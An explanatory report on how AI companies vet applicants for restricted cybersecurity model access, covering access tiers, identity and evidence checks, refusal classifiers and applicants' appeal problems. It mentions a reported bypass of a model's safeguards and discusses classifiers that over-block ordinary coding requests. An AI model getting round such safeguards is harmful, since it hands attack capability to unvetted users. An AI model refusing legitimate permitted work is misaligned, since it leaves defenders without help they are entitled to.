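# How AI companies judge the stated purpose of applicants for restricted cybersecurity models

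## Why AI companies restrict security work and grant exceptions

In a cybersecurity access programme, an AI company relaxes some of the controls on its models for approved applicants, or offers them a restricted model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs one called the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs one called Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. Both companies ask applicants who they are and what they intend to do with the model. Neither has published a scoring rubric, so outsiders know the process only from the companies' guidance and applicants' accounts.

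The programmes exist because computer security is dual-use. Knowledge that helps a hospital close a gap in its network also helps a thief get through it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work for this reason. Anyone can still use these models to review code or patch a known flaw, but approval matters for work that comes closer to an attack.

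### Why the wording of a request settles so little

Most security work starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what the system's owner never intended, such as read private records or take over the machine. An exploit is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In a penetration test, an organisation has people try to break into its systems within agreed limits and report how they did it. A red team imitates a real adversary, often over weeks and without warning the staff responsible for detecting attacks. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find vulnerabilities and report them under published rules.

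Penetration testers and red teams do much of what intruders do. They get in by unexpected routes, give an ordinary account administrator rights and move from one machine to the next. Unlike intruders, they have authorisation, meaning permission to test the system from someone with authority over it. But an intruder can falsely claim to have that permission in a request.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Suppose two people send that request with the same file attached. One maintains the file and wants to repair it before the next release. The other copied it from a company's server and is looking for a way back in. A good answer would help both equally. Both write "my code", and the text doesn't show who owns the code or where the findings will go.

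Companies can judge many requests without asking about motive, such as a demand for ransomware or a question about setting up a firewall. In describing the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classed some requests as prohibited and others as benign, and divided the dual-use requests in between into a high-risk group and a low-risk group. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expected to block high-risk requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways of limiting access to people it knew to be acting in good faith.

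Anthropic said that defenders gain more than attackers do from finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities. It therefore aimed to block only the automatic generation of exploits and what it called high-uplift finding, the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. By that reasoning, the right level of restriction depends partly on what other companies' models can do, and it will change as those models improve.

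### Two safeguards and two kinds of error

Companies enforce these limits in two main ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help stealing credentials. They also use a classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the model, checks the exchange as it happens, and blocks the model's response when it detects a potentially harmful request or answer.

How a company grants an exception depends on the safeguard. It can loosen the classifiers for an approved customer without changing the model. For instance, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A company can also train a second model that refuses less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its general model GPT-5.4.

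Any such control will sometimes stop a defender and sometimes let an attacker through, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch and accepted that users would find the extra blocks frustrating.

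In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes getting a message in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that a request appeared to violate the company's usage policy. The message linked to the Cyber Verification Program, and Helton was approved for dual-use work a few days after registering. That delay is modest for one practitioner, but a team responding to a break-in might not be able to wait that long.

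As AI models become more capable, they can help attackers do more damage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had chosen not to release generally, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault. Only a small number of experts used to be able to find and exploit such flaws, which gave software some protection.

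The same skill is useful to defenders, and turning them away leaves many flaws in their systems for someone else to find. Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

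### Judging the user and the purpose

If a company can't judge a request from its text alone, it has to learn something about the person who sent it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report on giving defenders preferential access to AI, proposed a scheme for authorising security researchers before either company had opened its programme. Most users would get a model whose classifiers filter out dual-use requests. Researchers with an established reputation, for example through a bug bounty programme or a university, could use stronger features. They would have to prove their identity when they signed up and each time they used those features, and accept closer logging of their activity in return for the access.

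The report's main example was the proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals can build them into malware. The report argued against denying the capability to everyone, because attackers may get something similar from openly downloadable models or by stealing a restricted one, leaving defenders with weaker tools than the attackers have. It also predicted that developers would hesitate for fear of legal liability, and suggested that governments might offer protection to those that followed an agreed scheme.

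OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) put the same idea into company policy. In OpenAI's view, risk depends not only on the model but also on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. OpenAI also said that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it wanted objective criteria it could apply more and more automatically. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Axios was less sure that a company could stay out of that decision, and described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry. Axios has the stronger argument, because the company still writes the automatic rules, even if they may treat applicants more evenly.

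Companies consider purpose as well as identity because a qualified tester with a valid passport can still attack a system that nobody asked them to test. OpenAI says the factors it weighs include the intended use case, identity, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. In its guidance for the first version of its programme, Anthropic invited applications from people whose use case had "a legitimate defensive purpose" and had run into the safeguards.

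### From February to October 2026

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only arrangement.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology and finance organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. On 14 April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users and said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks on high-risk security requests, and invited professionals who needed those capabilities for legitimate work to join a new Cyber Verification Program. Security Boulevard's *The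 Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* dates both the release and the invitation to 16 April. The first version of the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos remained available only to the Glasswing partners.

OpenAI began a limited preview of another specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026) and launched Daybreak on 11 May. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes three levels at launch: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised tasks such as authorised red teaming.

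On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial model.

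The government lifted the restriction in stages. A Commerce Department letter of 26 June allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). By 30 June the government had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. If so, ordinary programmers bore much of the burden of the stricter classifier, which kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

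OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current Blue and Red tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on 10 August. Anthropic announced plans to widen its programme in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) on 21 August. On 6 October, it replaced the Cyber Verification Program's single level with three access tiers and merged Project Glasswing into them, moving Glasswing members to the highest tier.

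### The tiers in late 2026

An access tier is a level of approval with its own permitted activities, evidence requirements and security controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports a test of how much the tier matters. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multistage cyber operations, and ran each challenge five times under each access setting. Without programme access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, so the 16 failures reflect the limits of its skill. The low score under Defense Access is roughly as expected, because planning and executing cyber operations is closer to a red team's work than to a defender's.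 The test therefore gives little information about how often Defense Access interrupts malware analysis or the investigation of a break-in.

The table lists the tiers as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI describe them. Anthropic offers the same families of models at every tier and varies the safeguards, whereas OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards. Higher tiers generally require more from the applicant, and some activities are prohibited for everyone.

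| Tier | Main work covered | Who may apply | Models and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting intrusions, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models; no default limit on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Same model families; up to 75 users |
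| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Same model families; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, ranking vulnerabilities and checking patches | Individuals, enterprises and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models; standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 models |
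| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 models as well; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

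## How a request for access is reviewed

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to review requests for access to any model that could help someone cause severe harm, including through cyberattacks. The developer would first work out how people might misuse the model, weigh that against the benefits, and write a policy on which uses justify access. It would then ask each applicant for a statement of intended use and compare that statement with the policy.

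With a written policy, a reviewer can check an applicant's statement of purpose against a fixed standard. Without one, the reviewer can only judge whether the request sounds reasonable, which favours applicants who write well. Shah and colleagues liken the statement to the protocols that many universities require from scientists before they begin dual-use research.

Shah and colleagues proposed a separate "user policy" for checking an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, modelled on the checks that banks run on new customers. A developer could ask for government identification, search terrorist lists and news coverage, and look through the person's past queries for attempts to get around safeguards. It could also look harder at riskier applicants, as banks do when they find out who ultimately owns a company. Shah and colleagues called access control for AI an emerging area and reported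 no trial of their scheme.

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) argued that developers should assess groups of users by their goals, resources, time and skill at drawing capabilities out of a model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposed stricter checks for higher risks. For moderate risks, a commercial identity service costing under $2 per user would be enough, mainly because it would deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. For high risks, developers would rely on existing professional certifications. Anthropic's programme now follows much the same pattern, with identity checks at the lowest tier and professional evidence above it.

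### Purpose, identity, competence, security and benefit

Suppose a hospital's security team states that it intends to use the model to test whether an attacker could reach its patient records through a newly published flaw. To establish identity, the reviewer needs to confirm that the hospital exists and that the applicant works there. Competence is whether the team can run the test without bringing down the records system. Security controls determine how easily an outsider could take over the team's account and use the model. The reviewer may also ask who would benefit from the work, which here includes the patients.

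An applicant can be strong on one of these criteria and weak on another. A famous security firm might describe work that the policy excludes. A small charity might have an excellent purpose but share one password among six people, so approving it could also give access to anyone who stole the password. Rewarding competence is awkward because a skilled tester can get more out of the model for bad purposes as well as good ones.

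The factors OpenAI weighs include purpose, identity, wider benefit and risk, but it has not defined them or said how much each one matters. The wider benefit factor presumably favours people whose work protects many others, such as the maintainer of a widely used program, over a company that wants to secure only its own network. OpenAI does not list competence, but it may ask organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities during the review.

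### OpenAI's procedure

Anyone at a company can start an application for Daybreak, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. The company applies once for both ChatGPT and the API, which lets other software call OpenAI's models.

The application begins with an intake form. In August 2026, OpenAI's form had sections on the organisation, its existing relationship with OpenAI, its intended use of the programme, and the person applying. The first question on the current form, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government entity or is working on behalf of one. Applicants must still provide "professional use-case information". OpenAI warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers can delay or prevent approval, and applicants must be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access.

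Under the August terms, the answers became part of the customer's contract. The customer vouched for their accuracy and promised to report material changes. A false or misleading answer counted as a material breach, and OpenAI could suspend or end access without a refund. OpenAI may be unable to test a company's claim about what it will do next month, but the contract gives the company a reason to be truthful. That reason is much weaker for a front company with no business to lose, so OpenAI also needs to check that the business is real.

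According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-verification company Persona emails the contact named on the form to carry out a Know Your Business check, which verifies that the organisation exists and is what it says it is. OpenAI then runs what it calls internal eligibility and suitability checks. It does not describe them, but this is presumably when it compares the stated use with what each tier allows.

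OpenAI then decides whether the organisation qualifies for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both. Approval for Blue does not carry over to Red, and buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee access to either. The confirmation should identify the approved models, who may use them and which accounts they should use. After approval, OpenAI advises teams to start with a narrow defensive task and to name who will run it and who will review it, but this is not a condition of access.

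The August terms tied permission more closely to purpose for government applicants. Their work had to support an approved government mission, a government computing environment or infrastructure that a government had recognised as protected. A contractor with this access could not use it for its own corporate security, even for defensive work.

OpenAI has a different process for individuals. Before they can start the identity check, they must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of sign-in rules. They must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves the person signing in has it with them. OpenAI cannot approve anyone in a region where Daybreak is unavailable, whatever their purpose.

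### Anthropic's procedure

Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program use an online portal. An organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number, along with identification for the person applying. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. At every tier, Anthropic also tells applicants to "Describe what your team does and how you’ll use Claude." The answer lets a reviewer compare an organisation's present work with its plans. A payroll company that wants to develop exploits, for example, would need to explain why.

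Applicants must also formally state that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in, and replace API keys at least every seven days. An API key lets software use an account, so a stolen key can give a thief access to the model. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant sign-in, company email accounts, devices controlled by the organisation, limits on outbound network connections and background checks.

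Red Team Access also requires professional evidence, which depends on the kind of organisation applying.

| Applicant for Red Team Access | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current audit certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one of: certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |
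| Established security or testing firm | One item in the firm's own name: a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability, authority to assign entries in that catalogue, full membership of the incident-response association FIRST, or a recognised testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm without any of those items | Business registration at least one year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
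| Government red team | The team's name, leader and approximate size; the same confirmation of advance approval; and one of: certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |

The catalogue mentioned in the table is CVE, a public list of known vulnerabilities. Critical infrastructure operators can cite a legal security obligation in their sector as proof of a security programme, but they must also show that they are listed in the sector's registry. A company that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply instead. Anthropic says that meeting the requirements in a row of the table does not guarantee approval.

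An established firm may need to submit only one item, while a smaller firm has to submit four. That seems reasonable if an accreditation body has already examined the established firm's staff and methods. It is harder to justify if the one item is a vulnerability credit, which a firm can earn with a single discovery and which shows little about how it supervises its testers.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Earlier in October, Anthropic had a single target of seven business days, asked for one application, and placed the applicant at the highest tier the information supported. Applicants can now receive a lower tier while Anthropic considers their request for a higher one. A penetration testing firm can therefore start analysing malware under Defense Access before it hears whether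 it may develop exploits. Applicants cannot edit or withdraw an application after submitting it, but Anthropic may ask them for more information.

Anthropic sets no target time for deciding Specialized Access requests because it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. These applicants must also have single sign-on, which puts staff logins under central control, and managed devices with malware protection. They must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that banks use to transfer money. Running such a system does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most critical infrastructure operators. Former Project Glasswing members did not need new approval to use current models at this tier.

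Anthropic has not said what part the US government plays in these reviews or whether the government can veto an applicant. In August, Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, focusing on those who protect critical infrastructure. It later said the two were working to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

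Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or a page from the body that issued a credential. If no public link exists, they should upload the full, dated document. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence should match the organisation or person under review, and all links, including those to bug bounty profiles, should be publicly accessible.

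Anthropic says this evidence speeds up a review. It also makes fraud harder. Anyone can write a LinkedIn profile or alter a screenshot, but to appear in a certification directory an impostor would have to deceive the certifying body as well. Matching the names guards against a criminal applying with a real tester's certificate, which is easy to find online. The same rule can cause problems for honest firms, for instance if they trade under one name and hold their accreditation under a parent company's.

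Anthropic accepts an applicant's own website as evidence for some items, such as a page that lists a certificate or describes testing services. This is weaker proof than a registry because the applicant controls the page, but customers and the certifying body can see the claim and object.

Most of this evidence establishes identity and competence. A vulnerability credit shows that a firm found a flaw, and an audit certificate shows that an organisation manages its own security systematically. A reviewer can't learn from either what the team will ask Claude to do. A redacted statement of work is more useful for this, because it records the work a tester and a client agreed on. But it describes a past job, so the reviewer has to infer that the next one will be similar.

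Reviewers have less evidence for some of the security controls. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on API keys by requiring Defense Access customers to use keys that expire within seven days. But Anthropic can't tell from an account whether a company ran background checks on its testers, and its published instructions ask only for the company's attestation.

### How much the written purpose counts

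Without published approval rates or a rubric, outsiders can't measure how much a good statement of intended use improves an applicant's chances, but the published requirements suggest that the statement matters more at the higher tiers.

Stated purpose appears to matter least for individuals applying to OpenAI. The company's instructions cover their plan, account security and identity check, but do not mention a written description of their work. OpenAI lists intended use as a factor for Daybreak in general and may consider an individual's purpose in some other way.

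This fits OpenAI's stated preference for objective criteria that it can apply automatically. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. An automatic identity check doesn't depend on how well an applicant writes. But it also lets through a verified person with bad intentions, so OpenAI has to rely on the Blue tier's limits and on monitoring to contain any damage.

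Individuals applying to Anthropic have to describe their security work, but it is unclear how closely anyone reads the description. A little evidence comes from *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email Anthropic sent to one organisation under the earlier, single-level programme. Anthropic said it had reviewed the submission and adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". It gave basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work as examples of what the organisation could now do. These read like standard permissions, so the description may have helped the organisation qualify, but it does not seem to have set the limits of what the organisation received.

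An organisation's stated purpose also helps determine its access tier. In an example OpenAI gave in May 2026, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access would write a working exploit for a published vulnerability in a popular web framework, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run the exploit against a live target. A team that wants to confirm a patch on a test machine therefore needs less access than a team hired to break into a running website. OpenAI said that more specialised access is relevant only when the model still refuses authorised work.

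Anthropic applies a similar idea to Specialized Access, requiring applicants to detail what they can't do under Red Team Access, the tier below. A team that tests power grids would have to name a specific task, such as showing that an intruder could open a circuit breaker remotely, and explain why the lower tier blocks it. Granting a lower tier during the review helps because a team that already has Red Team Access can cite tasks that were actually blocked instead of predicting which ones would be.

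Some applicants may not need approval for their purpose. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and returns findings and suggested patches, but the customer can't prompt Mythos directly. Anthropic considers direct access much riskier because a malicious user could try to steer the model. A company that only wants to find and fix flaws in its own code therefore has a weak case for Red Team Access, even if its purpose is entirely defensive.

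An applicant with a good purpose can still be refused because of other facts about it, such as its customers or the country it works in. In October 2026, Anthropic said it might turn away an organisation whose main business falls outside defence or whose identity it can't confirm. Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which the organisation operates and the risk that someone will divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use.

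### Refusals, errors and second attempts

Applicants' complaints on OpenAI's community forum mostly concern the checks on individuals. The posts show what a refused applicant can find out, but not how common a problem is, since people whose applications go smoothly have little reason to post.

In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher at a large company reported completing Persona's identity check and then seeing a message that OpenAI either couldn't verify their identity or considered the account ineligible. The message did not specify which, although the two problems have different remedies. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the process did not support retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a bug, because the page kept showing an option to try again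 and a colleague had passed after trying several devices. They also said that Anthropic's programme had verified them instantly.

A poster in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* recorded the data passing between their browser and OpenAI. According to the post, OpenAI's system listed the account as eligible before Persona's identity check. Afterwards it listed the verification as failed but the account as still eligible. The poster accepted that this did not prove the check should have succeeded, and asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly. They said support staff answered by repeating the rules on overrides and appeals. The poster had a fair point, because a company can check that it recorded a decision correctly without reconsidering the decision itself.

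In August 2026, OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month reported reapplying and being found ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval.

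OpenAI did not say what the technical issue was. It may have let through people who did not meet the requirements, which would explain why some of them failed the second time. The second refusals could also have come from a fault OpenAI had not yet fixed. Users could not tell which explanation was right, and on 20 August OpenAI's guidance still ruled out retries and appeals.

OpenAI has since dropped that rule. By late November, its guidance let refused applicants try again if the verification page offered another attempt. Support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it, and the guidance describes no appeal. An eligibility page shows individuals the status of their plan, security keys and identity check. This page helps someone who registered the wrong kind of key, but not someone who failed the identity check for no apparent reason.

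Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. It recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence, and suggests checking that they used the right account and verification type. This is a new application, not an appeal, and Anthropic does not promise to explain the refusal or have someone else review the case. Applicants are still better off under this arrangement, because a firm that sent a broken link or an expired certificate can correct the mistake within about two weeks.

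Telling applicants whether the problem was with their identity, account or region would show honest applicants where to start and would help impostors little. Companies have a stronger reason to withhold details such as which document failed, because an impostor who learns that can forge a better one.

### Individuals and the higher tiers

Both companies reserve their higher tiers for organisations, whatever an individual intends to do. OpenAI says some individuals may have access to Daybreak Red as an exception, but offers no way to request an exception. A freelance penetration tester therefore can't apply for these tiers in their own name, even with respected certifications and a client's written permission.

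Setting up a company may not help someone who works alone. Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms requires a registration at least a year old and two certified testers, so a one-person company can't qualify. The route for established firms might suit such a company better, because it accepts a recent vulnerability credit in the firm's own name.

The companies' guidance does not explain the exclusion, but it may stem from the security requirements. Background checks, company accounts and centrally controlled devices all depend on an employer to supervise the people using the model. An organisation could also lose its registration and reputation if one of its staff misuses the access. By contrast, the scheme in the 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design* was open to individual researchers with an established reputation.

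The exclusion is hardest on independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic intends Defense Access for people such as bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers. That tier covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but exploit development falls under Red Team Access. Researchers often have to build a working exploit to convince a sceptical vendor, and it is unclear from Anthropic's short descriptions of the tiers how much of this work Defense Access would allow.

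## What makes a stated use specific enough to check

Neither company tells applicants how specific an answer about intended use has to be. In August 2026, OpenAI's enterprise form asked a single open question about how the applicant planned to use the programme. OpenAI's current guidance adds that reviewers may ask which defensive work an organisation wants to support and which account it expects to use. An applicant could answer all of this with "we do security research". That would be true of most applicants, but a criminal looking for flaws in other people's servers could write the same thing.

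A vague answer is also very hard to prove false. Under OpenAI's August terms, a customer that gave a false answer was in breach of contract, but almost nothing it did with the model could make "we do security research" false. Apart from banning abuse, the terms limited customers only to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", so any tighter limit had to come from the applicant's own answers.

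A bounded use case is a stated use with limits that someone else can check: named systems, permission, tasks, people and an expected result. One test is to imagine giving an outsider the statement and a record of one thing the applicant did with the model. The use case is bounded if the outsider can tell whether that action fell within it. "Security research" fails this test because almost any action would fit.

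### The elements of a bounded use case

The table breaks a bounded use case into seven elements. No company has published such a list, so the elements are inferred from the questions Anthropic and OpenAI ask and from the rules organisations write for people who test their systems.

| Element | The reviewer's question | How someone could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | What will the team work on? | Look up who registered the web address or publishes the code |
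| Authority | Who has agreed to the work? | Confirm who owns the system, or contact the person who gave permission |
| Task | What will the model help the team do? | Compare the task with the tier's permitted activities and the team's usual work |
| Expected result | What will exist when the work is done? | Ask to see a patch, a report or a test record |
| People | Who will run the model, and who will review the output? | Match the names to staff and to user accounts |
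| Test environment | What could the work damage? | Ask how the team separates its tests from live systems |
| Need for extra access | Why is the ordinary model not enough? | Try the same request on the ordinary model |

A reviewer could make some of these checks, such as looking up a web address, in minutes. Others depend on the applicant's cooperation, and a few are possible only once the work has started and the company can compare account activity with the use the applicant described.

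The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a good public example of how to write down a system and a task. CISA wrote it for federal agencies that invite the public to report flaws in their websites. In the scope section, an agency lists the addresses that people may test. CISA's sample entry for one domain includes four named hosts and excludes nearly everything else under that domain, including customers' applications. The sample also includes one source code repository. Anything the agency doesn't list is off limits, even if it connects to a listed system. Researchers who aren't sure about a system should ask before they start.

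CISA also lets an agency list only the systems that are off limits. That can work for an agency, which knows what it owns, but it would work badly in an application to an AI company because the reviewer would need a full inventory of the applicant's systems to know which ones were not excluded.

The template limits methods as well as targets. It rules out phishing, physical break-ins and attacks that overload a system. A researcher may use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm that a flaw exists, and may not use it to copy data or reach other systems. After confirming the flaw, or on finding sensitive data, the researcher must stop and notify the agency. An applicant who writes only "we will test our web server" doesn't say which methods the team will use or when it will stop. The team might only check whether a flaw is real, or it might use the flaw to take over the server and try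 to reach other systems, which may need a higher access tier.

CISA wrote these rules for agencies and researchers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that its reviewers use anything similar. But the template shows that a short list can settle most questions about what a piece of work includes.

An expected result is easiest to check when failure would be visible. OpenAI suggests that newly approved teams test their access by asking for a proof-of-concept exploit for one published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The sample request includes the flaw's catalogue number and links to the public record and the developers' notice. In OpenAI's example of a good outcome, the exploit makes the vulnerable version write a marker, and the patched version rejects the same input. An observer could see whether that had happened, but would have no comparable way to check a promise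 of "improved resilience".

Names matter partly because they can limit who gets access later. At Anthropic's two higher tiers, an administrator can add only members of the team named in the application, though Anthropic sets no such rule for Defense Access. Having a second person review the work also protects against mistakes, since a model can report a flaw that doesn't exist or write a patch that doesn't fix a real one. It makes deliberate misuse harder too, because a dishonest employee would have to fool or recruit a colleague.

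Knowing the test environment helps a company judge the risk of accidents more than the applicant's motive. An honest team can still crash a live payment system by running an exploit against it. OpenAI recommends that some teams trying out its code-scanning tool start with repositories that are lower-risk or don't run a live service.

Applicants can easily leave out why they need extra access, because someone who has just hit a block may think the need is obvious. Both companies' ordinary models already help with code review and patching, so an applicant who describes only that kind of work gives the reviewer a reason to refuse. In an example from OpenAI's onboarding guide, the model declines to build an exploit for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands without logging in, but offers to build a "defensive verifier" and explain how to detect and fix the problem. That offer could be enough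 for a team that only wants to know which of its servers have the flaw, but a team that has to prove its patch stops the attack may need the exploit itself, and can explain why in one sentence.

### OpenAI's advice on a first task

OpenAI recommends that customers it has already approved start with a "bounded" task. For most teams, it recommends "a narrow repository, branch, or alert scope", meaning one project's code, one working version of that code, or one warning from a monitoring tool. It also says the team should name who will run and review the task, work only on systems it owns or has explicit authorisation to assess, and keep people involved in decisions about serious findings.

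OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, a guide to its code-scanning tool, gives similar advice in more detail. When a repository is too large to scan as a whole, the team should pick a part with "a clear owner and security boundary", such as a billing component. After the scan, a person confirms that the tool examined the right version of the right code and dismisses any finding that the evidence doesn't support. The person then accepts one finding and asks for "one bounded patch". OpenAI warns against asking the tool to fix every finding in a single task.

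None of this is a published admission test. OpenAI says a team should start with a limited task on the exact account and model it plans to use, because the model may still refuse some higher-risk work after approval. If a small task fails, the team has fewer possible causes to investigate.

OpenAI sometimes asks for the same information directly. When it has set up a customer's access on the wrong account, the customer's correction request should include the first task the team plans to run, who will run it and who will review it. An applicant could sensibly give the same details in an application to answer several of a reviewer's likely questions in a few lines, but OpenAI has not said that this improves the chance of approval.

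### Why narrow, detailed or technical statements can still be vague

A statement can be broad and still be specific. One of CISA's sample entries covers every address under an agency's main domain, which could mean hundreds of systems, but anyone can look at an address and see whether it belongs. "A small internal tool" is narrow, yet a reviewer learns almost nothing from it. A large bank that wants to test all the code it owns can therefore write a specific statement, although the reviewer may still decide that the bank has asked for too much.

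An applicant can describe a specific use without security vocabulary. A hospital manager might write, "Our supplier sent a patch for the appointment system in March, and we want to check that it works before we install it." That sentence identifies a system, a task and a result. An expert can list many tools and techniques without identifying any of these. Technical terms help when they limit the work, as when a team gives the catalogue number of the flaw it wants to reproduce.

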